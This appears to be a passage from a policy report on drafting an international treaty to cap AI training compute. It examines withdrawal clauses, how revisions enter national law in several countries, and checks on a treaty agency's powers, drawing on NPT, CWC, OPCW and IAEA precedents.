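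Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three reviews in a row had failed, although he thinks the parties came remarkably close to agreement. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes each failure to a single regional issue. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its forces had occupied. Chatham House doubts that removing the dispute over Iran would have saved the 2026 conference, because other disputes were also close to causing a breakdown.

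The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) argues that a review conference should not be judged by whether it agrees on a final document, since most members showed commitment to the treaty. That is fair for the NPT, because its obligations continue whatever a review decides. If the treaty had needed a consensus at each review to stay in force, it would have ended in 1980, when the second review conference failed to reach one.

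A compute cap would suffer more from a failed review. If the parties could lower the cap only at conferences three years apart, one failure would leave it unchanged for six years. If it became, in effect, three times looser each year, it would end up 729 times as loose. The treaty should therefore provide another procedure for updating the numbers. Reviews are better suited to matters that change more slowly, such as whether the council has the right members. The parties should also vote on each decision separately, so that a dispute over one country does not block the other decisions.

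### Leaving the treaty

A government that keeps losing votes can, as a last resort, withdraw from the treaty. The threat of withdrawal restrains the agency, but some states' threats matter much more than others'. A compute cap would probably collapse if the United States or China left, while the agency could ignore a threat from a country without large data centres.

A treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal usually doesn't allow it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to permit it, the nature of the treaty implies it, or every party consents. A narrow exception covers fundamental changes that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks it might apply if an outside country gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties had.

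Most arms treaties include a withdrawal clause. The clauses in the NPT and the CWC both refer to "extraordinary events", and the NPT lets each state decide for itself whether such events justify leaving. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show that the NPT's drafters took this wording from an earlier treaty on nuclear tests and added conditions. A departing state must notify the UN Security Council and explain its reasons. The other parties can't block the withdrawal, but they have three months to respond.

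North Korea exploited a gap in this clause. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that the time served in 1993 excused it from giving new notice, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts. The IAEA's Board responded by declaring North Korea in further non-compliance and reporting it to the Security Council. Many states still don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty should specify that suspending a notice voids it and that any new notice restarts the full notice period.

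Notice periods for withdrawal vary widely. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Finke recommends four months, and Scher and colleagues require 12 months. Finke bases his figure on how fast an outside country could catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wants the parties to be free to respond before a rival finishes one. If no outside country could develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

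With a long notice period, a state that fears an outsider has to wait to leave the treaty while the outsider advances. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the outsider could get 1.8 times as much from the same computation after 90 days, 2.2 times after four months and ten times after a year. But if a rival could leave in 90 days, each member government would want to keep chips and engineers ready for a race, and those preparations would make the others more nervous. A short notice period therefore helps persuade hesitant governments to join but makes the treaty less stable once they have.

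Scher and colleagues put stability first. During the 12 months, a departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later works towards superintelligence, their draft allows other states to respond with sabotage or military strikes. They acknowledge that these terms go beyond any precedent they found. A government with a large AI industry might refuse to sign a treaty with such harsh terms for leaving.

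The terms would also be hard to apply to the two most important members, the United States and China. Articles III and XV don't remove a council member's veto when it gives notice of withdrawal, so either country could block decisions about its own chips while it was leaving. A treaty should suspend a departing member's vote. It could also require 12 months' notice in ordinary cases and four months' when inspectors or satellite images confirm that a country outside the treaty is building a data centre capable of exceeding the cap.

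## Giving revisions effect in national law

A state must follow each treaty revision that binds it, but its companies follow national law. If an agency lowers a compute cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP and a country's statute still contains the old figure, a developer there can lawfully carry out a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The country is then in breach of the treaty, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars it from using its own law as an excuse.

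The size of this gap depends on the country's constitution. In Britain and Canada, a treaty changes nothing for companies until the legislature, or an official acting under a statute, brings it into national law. Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, by contrast, treaty provisions and even decisions of international institutions can bind people directly once the government has published them. But a treaty that requires governments to forbid something still needs a national offence and a penalty. Article VII of the CWC, for example, obliges each party to pass criminal laws against what the treaty prohibits. When the parties added nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the OPCW issued guidance that set no deadline but reminded them to review their legislation and implement the change "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes".

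### Three ways to close the gap

The fastest method is a statute that refers to the treaty's rules "as amended from time to time". A lower cap then binds companies on the day it binds the state. The constitutional risk is that legislators would be letting other governments partly write domestic law. Companies may also find it hard to know what the law is, which matters most when breaking it is a crime. A statute can reduce both risks by adopting only the figure in a named annex, and only within a stated range such as 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and by delaying penalties until the government publishes the new figure.

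A statute can instead let a minister copy each revision into regulations. A national official is then accountable for the rule, and the legislature can usually annul it. The minister can also settle practical questions, such as what happens to training runs already under way. But ministers can be slow or refuse, and a court may strike down a regulation that goes beyond the statute. If the statute defines the power vaguely, a minister could also use a small treaty revision to justify much wider controls.

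Passing a new act each time raises the fewest constitutional doubts, but it brings back the delay that delegated authority was meant to remove. If the legislature votes no, the revision still binds the country, which is then in breach. This method makes sense for a revision that creates a new crime or lets inspectors into new places, but much less sense for one that only changes a number.

### Senate consent in advance

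When the US Senate consents to a treaty, it also consents to any revision procedure in it, so the president does not need another Senate vote for each change made under that procedure.

Senators understood this when they considered the CWC. They approved it by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than the required two-thirds, and attached 28 conditions (Clinton, 1997, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Their resolution treats amendments to the treaty very differently from additions to its lists of chemicals (U.S. Senate, 1997).

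Condition 6 requires the president to submit to the Senate "any amendment to the Convention adopted by an Amendment Conference". It also requires the American representative to attend every such conference and vote for or against each proposal. Without this requirement, the United States could have abstained and been bound without the Senate's consent, because an amendment under Article XV also binds states that abstained. Under the condition, an American no vote defeats the amendment, and a yes vote sends it to the Senate, where 34 of the 100 senators can block it for every party to the treaty.

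Condition 23 deals with additions to the schedules, and it gives the Senate information instead of a vote:

1. Within 10 days of the director-general circulating a proposal, the president notifies the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee.
2. Within 60 days of circulation, or 30 days after the executive council recommends the change if that is sooner, the president reports on its likely effects on American industry, national security and treaty obligations.
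3. Before the council acts, the president must "consult promptly with the Senate as to whether the United States should object".

An objection would only move the decision to the conference, where other states could outvote the United States. The condition also covers only additions. For example, it did not apply to the 2004 proposal that let Libya convert a weapons plant, because that proposal added no chemical.

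The first real test came with the proposals to list Novichoks and other nerve agents. The OPCW document containing the joint proposal is dated 25 October 2018, so the president's report was due around 24 December. The Commerce Department did not ask companies about the likely effects until 14 August 2019, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of Proposed Additions to the "Annex on Chemicals"* (2019), so a report submitted on time could not have used their answers. By then the council had recommended the joint proposal, and the period for objecting to it had ended. The delay did little harm because the United States was a sponsor and the chemicals had no known commercial use. For a compute cap, the industry survey would need to come before the president's report, because it could be the Senate's best evidence of what the cap would cost.

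The Senate would probably demand similar terms for an AI treaty, and some of its other conditions suggest what those terms might be. In Condition 25, the Senate declares that it intends to consider agreements only as treaties if they limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". A cap that covered military AI could fit that description. Condition 28 requires a warrant from an American judge when a site's owner refuses to admit inspectors. If the Senate attached the same condition to an AI treaty, an agency could not remove the warrant requirement for data centres by rewriting its inspection manual.

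### NRDC v. EPA

Senate consent to a procedure doesn't settle whether its results are law in the United States. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced that question in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing it by 2005, except for uses that the treaty's parties agreed were critical.

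In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties had also agreed on conditions, including that countries should permit new production only where stocks were insufficient. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full amount, although American stocks were apparently at least as large as the whole allowance.

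The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. The Clean Air Act permits exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the protocol lets its parties decide the exemptions. NRDC argued that the parties' decisions therefore limited what the EPA could lawfully allow.

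The court rejected this and held that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". Judge Randolph wrote that if they were, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He did not decide whether the Constitution forbids either. He read the protocol as creating a political commitment, which governments enforce by negotiating with each other. He imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, whose parties later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. He thought nobody would say that this agreement had changed American law.

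The ruling is narrow. Congress had defined the protocol to include later adjustments, and both sides accepted that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to decide whether an American judge could enforce an adjustment. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". The court's constitutional concern would still seem to apply to adjustments, since they also change a treaty without a new Senate vote.

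If a conference under an AI treaty lowered a cap through an informal decision, an American court might follow this case and treat the decision as a diplomatic promise rather than as law. To avoid that, the treaty should make each revision a formal change to an annex, and Congress should name that annex in the statute that implements the treaty.

Congress can also write a statute that excludes later revisions. A 1998 change to the Clean Air Act tied the methyl bromide phase-out to the Montreal Protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and barred the EPA from imposing a stricter schedule. The act's general definition of the protocol, by contrast, includes later revisions automatically.

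### The dispute over delegation

The court noted significant debate over whether the Constitution allows international bodies to make American law, citing Julian Ku's *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations* (2000) and Edward Swaine's *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004). Ku worries about moving federal power to institutions outside the Constitution's system of accountability. Swaine finds such delegations easier to defend, partly because they spread power instead of concentrating it.

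The sceptics' best argument is about accountability. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and American voters can't remove the foreign governments that outvote their own. Defenders can correctly reply that, under American law, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute. But that statute would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and using it to escape a revision would put the United States in breach of the treaty.

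Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, questioned whether decisions of international organisations are no more than the "political commitment" the court described. The doubt seems justified, because the protocol bans methyl bromide except where the parties decide otherwise. A country that goes beyond their decision therefore arguably violates the treaty itself, whether or not its own courts can act. The court supported its reading by noting that the other parties had not used the protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States, but governments have many reasons not to accuse a powerful partner.

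The Supreme Court has not resolved the matter. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a broad grant of power to a federal agency, but that case did not involve a foreign body.

Given this uncertainty, the safest American design would probably have a federal official adopt each revision by regulation, under a statute that sets clear limits. The official's freedom to refuse would answer much of the constitutional objection. But that freedom would also let a president who disliked a lower cap ignore it, so Congress might set a deadline for the official to decide and require published reasons for any refusal.

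### Britain, Germany and China

Britain has the fewest legal obstacles to automatic updating. A treaty can't change rights at home without an act of Parliament, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Miller* (2017), but Parliament can pass any act it likes. Section 306A of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 lets ministers write regulations that refer to international shipping rules, including any later amendments. An amendment to MARPOL can then take effect in British law without new regulations.

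Parliament has little chance to intervene at that stage. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally makes the government wait 21 sitting days before it ratifies a treaty, and the House of Commons can block ratification. The act does not cover decisions made under a treaty unless they amend or replace it. Even a revision that does amend the treaty may fall outside the procedure if it takes effect without ratification, because ratification is the step the Commons can block.

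German law sets firmer limits. Article 59 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the legislature's consent to treaties on political relations or matters of federal legislation. Under Article 80, a statute can empower ministers to make regulations but must specify the content, purpose and scope of that power. In 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed the government to agree to a new NATO strategy without a new parliamentary vote because the strategy stayed within the programme that parliament had approved. Lowering an existing cap would probably pass this test, but adding a new duty to limit the computation used to run models might not.

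Criminal penalties are harder to update automatically in Germany. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a penalty clause in a beef labelling law because it let a ministry decide which breaches of European rules were crimes. A German law that threatened prison for exceeding "the agency's current cap" would need to define the offence more fully.

Under Article 19 of China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, amending a treaty follows the same procedure as concluding it, so an important amendment goes back to the legislature's standing committee. Lists of controlled chemicals follow a quicker procedure, in which a ministry proposes them and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves them. The industry ministry appears to have issued an updated list in June 2020, the month the new nerve agents came under international control. Chinese courts can't strike down such a list as unconstitutional,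 so the speed of an update depends almost entirely on whether the leadership wants it.

### How long the 2019 chemical changes took

Canada co-sponsored the joint proposal on Novichoks and still took four years to bring all its own rules into line.

| Step | Date | Days after the change bound all parties |
|---|---|---|
| Change enters into force for all parties | 7 June 2020 | 0 |
| Official date "in force for Canada" | 5 February 2021 | 243 |
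| Canada updates its import controls | 24 June 2022 | 747 |
| Canada corrects its implementing act | 20 June 2024 | 1,474 |

The February 2021 date comes from the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), which does not explain it. The convention gave Canada no right to a later date. The most likely explanation is that Canada dates a change from its own formal approval, even when the change already binds it. *Treaty Actions Taken by Canada in 2022* lists other measures that entered into force for Canada years after they took effect internationally. In one case, amendments to an annex automatically bound every party, including Canada, in September 2019. The cabinet authorised Canada's acceptance in April 2022, citing conformity with Canadian treaty practice.

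The pandemic may have added to the delay. The Government of Canada (2020) presented the chemical changes to Parliament in March 2020, just before normal sittings stopped.

Canada's implementing act should not have needed an update, because it defined the convention "as amended from time to time pursuant to Article XV". The act also reprinted parts of the convention in a schedule that did not contain the new chemicals, but another clause provided that the convention prevailed if the two differed. The act therefore probably covered the chemicals from the start, although anyone who read only the schedule would have thought it did not.

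The government introduced Bill C-9, the House of Commons of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020), to delete the schedule. The bill is barely a page long. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended that summer, and a second bill lapsed before the 2021 election. A third reached the Senate in June 2022 and became law two years later, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2022). The delay came from competition for parliamentary time, not from a dispute over chemical weapons. If updating a compute cap had depended on this legislation and training efficiency had tripled each year, the cap would have become more than 80 times looser between June 2020 and June 2024.

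Trade controls changed somewhat faster because the cabinet could amend them by regulation. Canada updated its export controls in 2021 by adopting a new edition of a policy manual. Import controls took a year longer, according to the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Import Control List* (2022), even though the government skipped public consultation on the ground that the treaty left it no choice. The delay mattered little because only two bodies in Canada had licences to possess Schedule 1 chemicals, and both belonged to the government. A similar delay in updating AI rules would matter more in a country with many AI companies.

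It is unclear when the United States added the 2019 chemicals to its own regulations. US criminal law did not depend on the update, because a 1998 statute already banned chemical weapons and, like the convention, defined them by their purpose. The update mattered for declarations, inspections and trade.

Another American change shows why an official with the power to update a rule also needs a deadline for using it. In July 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered the concentration above which companies must declare mixtures containing certain Schedule 2 chemicals. The OPCW's conference had agreed on guidelines for lower limits in December 2009, more than thirteen years earlier.

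### Compute thresholds in existing AI laws

Several governments have already had to decide who may change a compute threshold, although none of their laws refers to an international agency.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| US executive order on AI (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Secretary of Commerce |
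| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | State legislature |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Government, by presidential decree |

California chose the slowest method, under which only the legislature can update the definition of a frontier model. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency update the definition by regulation, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. South Korea's legislature left the numerical threshold out of its act, so the government can revise it without returning to parliament.

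The EU's procedure is the most developed. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission must revise the threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the EU's treaties allow only for non-essential parts of a law.

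As a safeguard, Article 97 lets either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, block a delegated act by objecting within three months of the Commission adopting it. Either can extend this period by another three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts, which lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold becomes about 1.8 times looser during a three-month wait and 3.2 times looser during a six-month one. These waits are long for an emergency but much shorter than for any treaty amendment described so far.

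As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have used this power, and the threshold remains 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission has less need to hurry than an agency in charge of a cap would, because the threshold only creates a presumption. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

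The EU could not carry out an AI treaty through Article 51 alone. The article lets the Commission change which models carry extra duties, but not ban a training run. It also ties each revision to the state of the art. If an international conference lowered a cap because governments had become less willing to accept risk, rather than because training had become more efficient, the Commission might have no legal basis for adopting the new figure. The EU would need a new law allowing the Commission to act on changes to the treaty's annex.

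## Keeping the agency within its powers

A government can copy every revision into national law and still believe that the agency had no right to make it. If enough governments believe this, they may stop funding the agency or cooperating with it, regardless of the treaty's terms. Drafters therefore have to limit the agency's powers in ways that sceptical governments can check, while leaving it enough power to update the rules.

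### The consent objection and the replies

The main objection to delegated authority is that it binds states and citizens to rules they never approved. A parliament that ratifies the treaty agrees to the procedure for revising a rule, but critics consider this much weaker consent than agreeing to the rule itself. Citizens have even less say than their government, which has a vote at the conference. They can elect a new government, but it will still be bound by the revision.

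Oona Hathaway argues in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008) that a state exercises its sovereignty when it delegates. A state that could never bind itself could not obtain binding promises from others. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, describes the same exchange in arms control, where a state that keeps a veto over an organisation's decisions usually has to let other states have one too. A government that gives up its right to refuse a lower compute cap gets the same concession from its rivals, but this is a good bargain only if the agency can detect cheating.

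Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle argue in *The Myth of International Delegation* (2008) that critics exaggerate the danger of delegation, because states have rarely given international bodies much power to bind them. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties broadly support this, since their strongest revision powers are narrow. But the argument gives little reassurance about an agency that could lower a compute cap for everyone, because that agency would be one of the rare exceptions.

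Laurence Helfer examines such exceptions in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008). Requiring consent creates what he calls a participation deficit, because states that contribute to a problem can stay outside the rules. Binding states without their consent can create a compliance deficit, because they have less reason to obey. He thinks a rule can avoid both deficits where states gain by complying once others do. A compute cap doesn't clearly meet that condition, because a state might gain most by secretly exceeding the cap while its rivals respected it. Binding that state by majority vote would then achieve little without inspections.

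Nico Krisch doubts that insisting on consent protects weak states. In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), he finds that when treaties are too slow, powerful governments often turn to informal clubs or act alone, which leaves other countries without a vote. American export controls on AI chips, for example, have affected many countries that had no part in writing them.

Jutta Brunnée's *COPing with Consent* (2002) comes closest to accepting the objection. It studies the conferences of the parties to environmental treaties, whose decisions often shape states' obligations without a new ratification. Brunnée argues that formal consent can't fully explain why states accept such rules, and that the quality of the process that produces them also matters. If she is right, ratification gives an agency legal authority, but the agency has to keep earning states' acceptance by letting them take part and explaining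 its decisions.

These replies work better for governments than for citizens. A treaty could reduce this difference by requiring that national parliaments receive notice of each proposed revision early enough to instruct their governments how to vote.

### Express and implied powers

Consent in advance covers only the powers that states gave the agency. These can be express powers, which the treaty states, or implied powers, which the treaty doesn't mention but the agency needs in order to carry out its tasks. If a treaty told an AI agency to verify that training runs stayed below a cap, the agency could reasonably infer a power to hire a laboratory. It would have a much weaker case for inferring a power to order chip manufacturers to build monitoring into their products.

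The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, accepted implied powers in 1949, when it held that the UN could claim compensation for the killing of one of its envoys although the UN Charter said nothing about such claims. But in 1996 the court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because the question fell outside the organisation's work on health. Orakhelashvili (2020) points out in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* that the court treated correct voting and legal power as separate issues. A resolution can pass by the required majority and still be *ultra vires*, or beyond the body's powers.

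An agency is usually the first judge of its own powers. A state that disagrees can protest, refuse to cooperate or withhold money. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeeping that they considered unauthorised. The General Assembly asked the ICJ for an opinion in December 1961, and seven months later the court found that the costs were legitimate UN expenses because peacekeeping fell within the work the Charter had assigned to the UN. The opinion was only advisory, and both countries continued to refuse to pay.

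### The OPCW's power to identify attackers

The OPCW faced a similar dispute over chemical attacks in Syria. From 2014 its investigators could report whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who was responsible. In 2015 a joint body of the OPCW and the UN began identifying the attackers under a Security Council mandate. It blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in late 2017. Meier (2018), in *Chemical Weapons Attacks*, explains that Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto.

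On 27 June 2018 a special session of the OPCW's conference adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), requires the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. If any other party asks, the director-general may also help it identify who carried out an attack on its territory.

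The choice of procedure determined the result. Abstentions don't count as votes at the OPCW, so the proposal received 77% of the votes cast, more than the required two-thirds. If abstentions had counted, it would have received 62% and failed. It would also have failed as an amendment to the convention, because a single vote against can defeat an amendment.

Russia argued that only an amendment could give the OPCW the power to assign blame. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, said that no OPCW organ had a mandate to do so and that attribution belonged to the Security Council. He objected to obligations that states "had not undertaken themselves upon signing" the convention. Russia later stressed that 111 of the 193 parties had not voted for the decision. The opponents included India and South Africa as well as Russia's close allies.

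Supporters relied on broad clauses in Article VIII of the convention. Under them, the conference may decide any matter within the convention's scope and must review compliance, and the secretariat carries out functions that the conference delegates to it. The director-general at the time, Ahmet Üzümcü, had also argued that nothing in the convention ruled out such a role. That test is too easy to pass, because an agency needs some positive basis for a power.

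Orakhelashvili considers the decision *ultra vires*. He accepts that attribution might fit the OPCW's general purpose but thinks the conference could not assign the task to the secretariat. In his view, verification concerns the weapons a state possesses, while attribution concerns its conduct in a conflict. He calls the mandate a "blank cheque" because the conference did not specify how it would control the investigators.

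His distinction between possession and conduct is not very convincing, because the convention already let inspectors investigate alleged attacks and report evidence about where the weapons came from. It is also hard to find the new obligation Russia complained of, apart from a share of the cost, since the decision did not require Syria to admit the new investigators.

The complaint about control is stronger. While the convention was still a draft, de Guttry (1991) wrote in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that the conference should attach precise principles and criteria to any function it delegated to the executive council. That advice would have helped with the 2018 decision, which required regular reports but set no standard of proof and gave an accused state no procedure for challenging a finding. The conference or the council could have sought an advisory opinion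 from the ICJ, with the UN General Assembly's permission, but neither is known to have tried.

The dispute quickly spread to the OPCW's budget. In October 2018 a draft budget that included the new work received 27 votes in the 41-member executive council, one short of the two-thirds needed for approval. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records that the conference passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. The conference had first rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a working group to review the plans. The OPCW had never voted on a budget before, according to Viet Nam News' *Russia warns of split in chemical arms body*. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment reported that adopting the budget still required drawn-out votes.

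Open opposition has since declined. Only eight states voted against the budget in 2023, although 66 did not vote, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank that is highly critical of Russia. Russia still rejects the power. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the executive council, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. Yet Russia remains a party and evidently still sees some value in the agency's findings. According to the Russian newspaper Izvestia, it hopes that OPCW experts will visit in 2027 in connection with its claims that Ukraine has used toxic chemicals.

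### The IAEA's state-level approach

The IAEA's dispute was about a change in how the secretariat used its existing powers. Traditional safeguards applied much the same inspection rules to every facility of a given type. Under the state-level approach, the agency considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and concentrates on the most plausible ways the country could make a weapon. This can save inspectors' time, but it also gives the secretariat more discretion.

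From 2012, the agency's plans to extend the approach met resistance, especially from Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), some governments were unsure whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the "state-level concept" meant the same thing. They asked which countries the approach would cover, whether the agency could check so much data, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run. Russia also questioned the use of information from third parties, which can include foreign intelligence services.

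Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, argued that applying safeguards was not the secretariat's exclusive responsibility. He said the agency's governing bodies could set the core parameters, and that this mattered more once inspections differed from state to state. His concern was reasonable, because an inspector who must treat every similar reactor alike has little room for favouritism, and a more flexible system needs some other protection against it.

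The secretariat replied that it was working within its existing legal authority. The director-general sent the Board a report in 2013, but governments wanted more detail. After a year of consultations, he issued a second report, IAEA (2014), to clarify the first, and the Board took note of it that September. The agency kept the approach, although no court or panel had ruled on its legality.

This dispute did less visible damage than the one at the OPCW, but the suspicion lasted. Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, correctly doubted that Russia's objections would disappear by mid-2013. Hibbs (2020) wrote that Washington and Moscow had been drifting apart on nuclear verification for about a decade. Iran's nuclear programme also contributed to this drift. Still, the secretariat could have answered many of the governments' questions before it tried to extend the approach.

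### Checks a drafter can write in

Clearer limits in the treaties might have made both disputes milder. The table lists seven checks an AI treaty could include, with rough estimates of the delay each would add.

| Check | Abuse it prevents | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and criteria for each power | Using a power for an unrelated aim | Little, if the criteria are measurable |
| Published reasons | Deciding on hidden political grounds | A few days |
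| Scientific advice | Relying on weak or selective evidence | Up to three months, or days if advisers work continuously |
| List of matters that may not be changed | Presenting a new kind of duty as a technical update | None for permitted revisions, years for the rest |
| Expiry dates | Keeping a power after the need has passed | None until renewal |
| Budget control | Expanding into work that states have not approved | Up to a year if states block the money |
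| Review by a court or panel | Acting beyond the treaty | Seven months to three years at the ICJ, perhaps 60 days for a standing panel |

*Purpose and criteria.* A treaty could let the agency lower a compute cap only to offset measured gains in training efficiency. If efficiency had improved fourfold, the agency could lower a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²⁴ but not to 10²⁴. A deeper cut would need the conference's approval, because it would mean accepting less risk than before. Estimates of efficiency gains vary widely, so the treaty should also specify who makes them and by what method. Otherwise, the agency could justify a deeper cut by choosing a higher estimate.

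If the agency publishes its reasons for changing a rule, governments can see whether it has applied the criteria. If the full reasons would reveal a dangerous training technique, the agency could publish a summary and give the full version to the executive council and the reviewers.

*Scientific advice.* The OPCW's director-general appoints its scientific advisers, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Findlay describes a similar board at the IAEA that advises the director-general rather than the member states. A director-general could quietly ignore such a board's advice, so an AI treaty should require the board to publish it. The treaty should also require advisers to disclose financial ties to AI companies, since many leading experts work for them.

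*Matters the agency may not change.* A list of these matters might include the treaty's purpose, its voting rules and the protection of trade secrets. It should also include powers that negotiators discussed and refused to grant. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had specified whether its agency, the OPCW, could identify attackers, the parties would have had much less to argue about in 2018.

An expiry date makes an agency justify its power again, but it can also let opponents easily end that power by blocking renewal. The joint investigation in Syria ended because Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. A treaty should therefore let a majority renew a power.

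*Budget control.* States can keep an agency from expanding by refusing to fund new work. But a minority could also block the budget to stop work that the treaty requires. The treaty could prevent this by extending the previous year's budget until states agree on a new one. Voluntary contributions can also fund work when the budget is blocked. Governments gave about €1.3 million towards the OPCW's new investigation team, according to SIPRI. But an agency that relies on donations may start to favour its donors.

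*Review.* The ICJ took seven months to answer the question about peacekeeping costs and about three years to dispose of the one about nuclear weapons. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap would become 1.9 times looser in just seven months. A standing panel with a 60-day deadline would be better. It should decide whether the agency had the power to act and followed the procedure, but leave the choice of figure to the agency. A lower cap could apply while the panel considered a complaint, but a higher one should wait until the panel had ruled.

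These delays need not add up. Advisers can publish efficiency estimates every month, so that their advice is ready before anyone proposes a revision.

### When an agency is too weak

An agency can also fail by not using the powers it has. According to Findlay, the IAEA has carried out only one special inspection, in Romania, at that country's invitation. He also describes a "culture of deferral" in the OPCW's early years, when difficult decisions remained unresolved. Its executive council tried to micromanage the secretariat, which contributed to a financial crisis four years after the agency was created.

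A treaty can keep an agency from being too timid by making action the default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council, or 31 of 41 members, vote to stop it. An AI treaty could require the director-general to propose a lower cap whenever measured efficiency has doubled since the last revision. Governments could still reject the proposal, but they would have to do so openly.

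Capture is a different problem, in which a state or company gains enough influence to make the agency serve its interests. In 2002 the United States led the removal of José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, a year into his second term. Meier writes that the US government feared the OPCW's work would undermine its case for war in Iraq, while Bustani's critics accused him of incompetence. A tribunal for international officials ruled in his favour in 2003, after the OPCW had replaced him. An AI treaty could require a published charge and an independent hearing before states could dismiss a director-general.

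Inspectors can also become too close to the people who supply their information. In the 1990s, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons recruited experts in intelligence methods. The Security Council shut it down after governments came to think it was too close to Western intelligence agencies. An AI agency would need engineers from AI companies and tips from intelligence services, so it would be exposed to influence from both.

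A voting bloc can capture a governing body without influencing its staff. After Russia lost the OPCW council election in November 2026, its envoy complained that states with shared military and political interests held more than a third of the seats, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The loss gave him a motive to say so. A bloc of that size could not adopt substantive decisions alone, but it could block them, because 14 of the 41 members are enough to prevent the required two-thirds majority.

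Poor staffing makes capture more likely. Findlay notes that most organisations in the UN family have had no real budget growth for decades. An AI agency would have to compete for engineers with some of the world's richest companies. If it couldn't hire enough engineers, it would have to rely on the companies' own measurements, however much legal power it had.

Lippert's evidence suggests that giving an agency more power is not enough to make an agreement succeed. He scored 19 European agreements on conventional weapons since the First World War and found only a weak link between overall delegation and success. The Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine failed despite scoring 6.5 out of 9 for delegation, and the Svalbard Treaty succeeded with a score of 1. Agreements that involved an international organisation or outside states tended to do better. The sample is small, and none of the agreements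 covered anything like AI.

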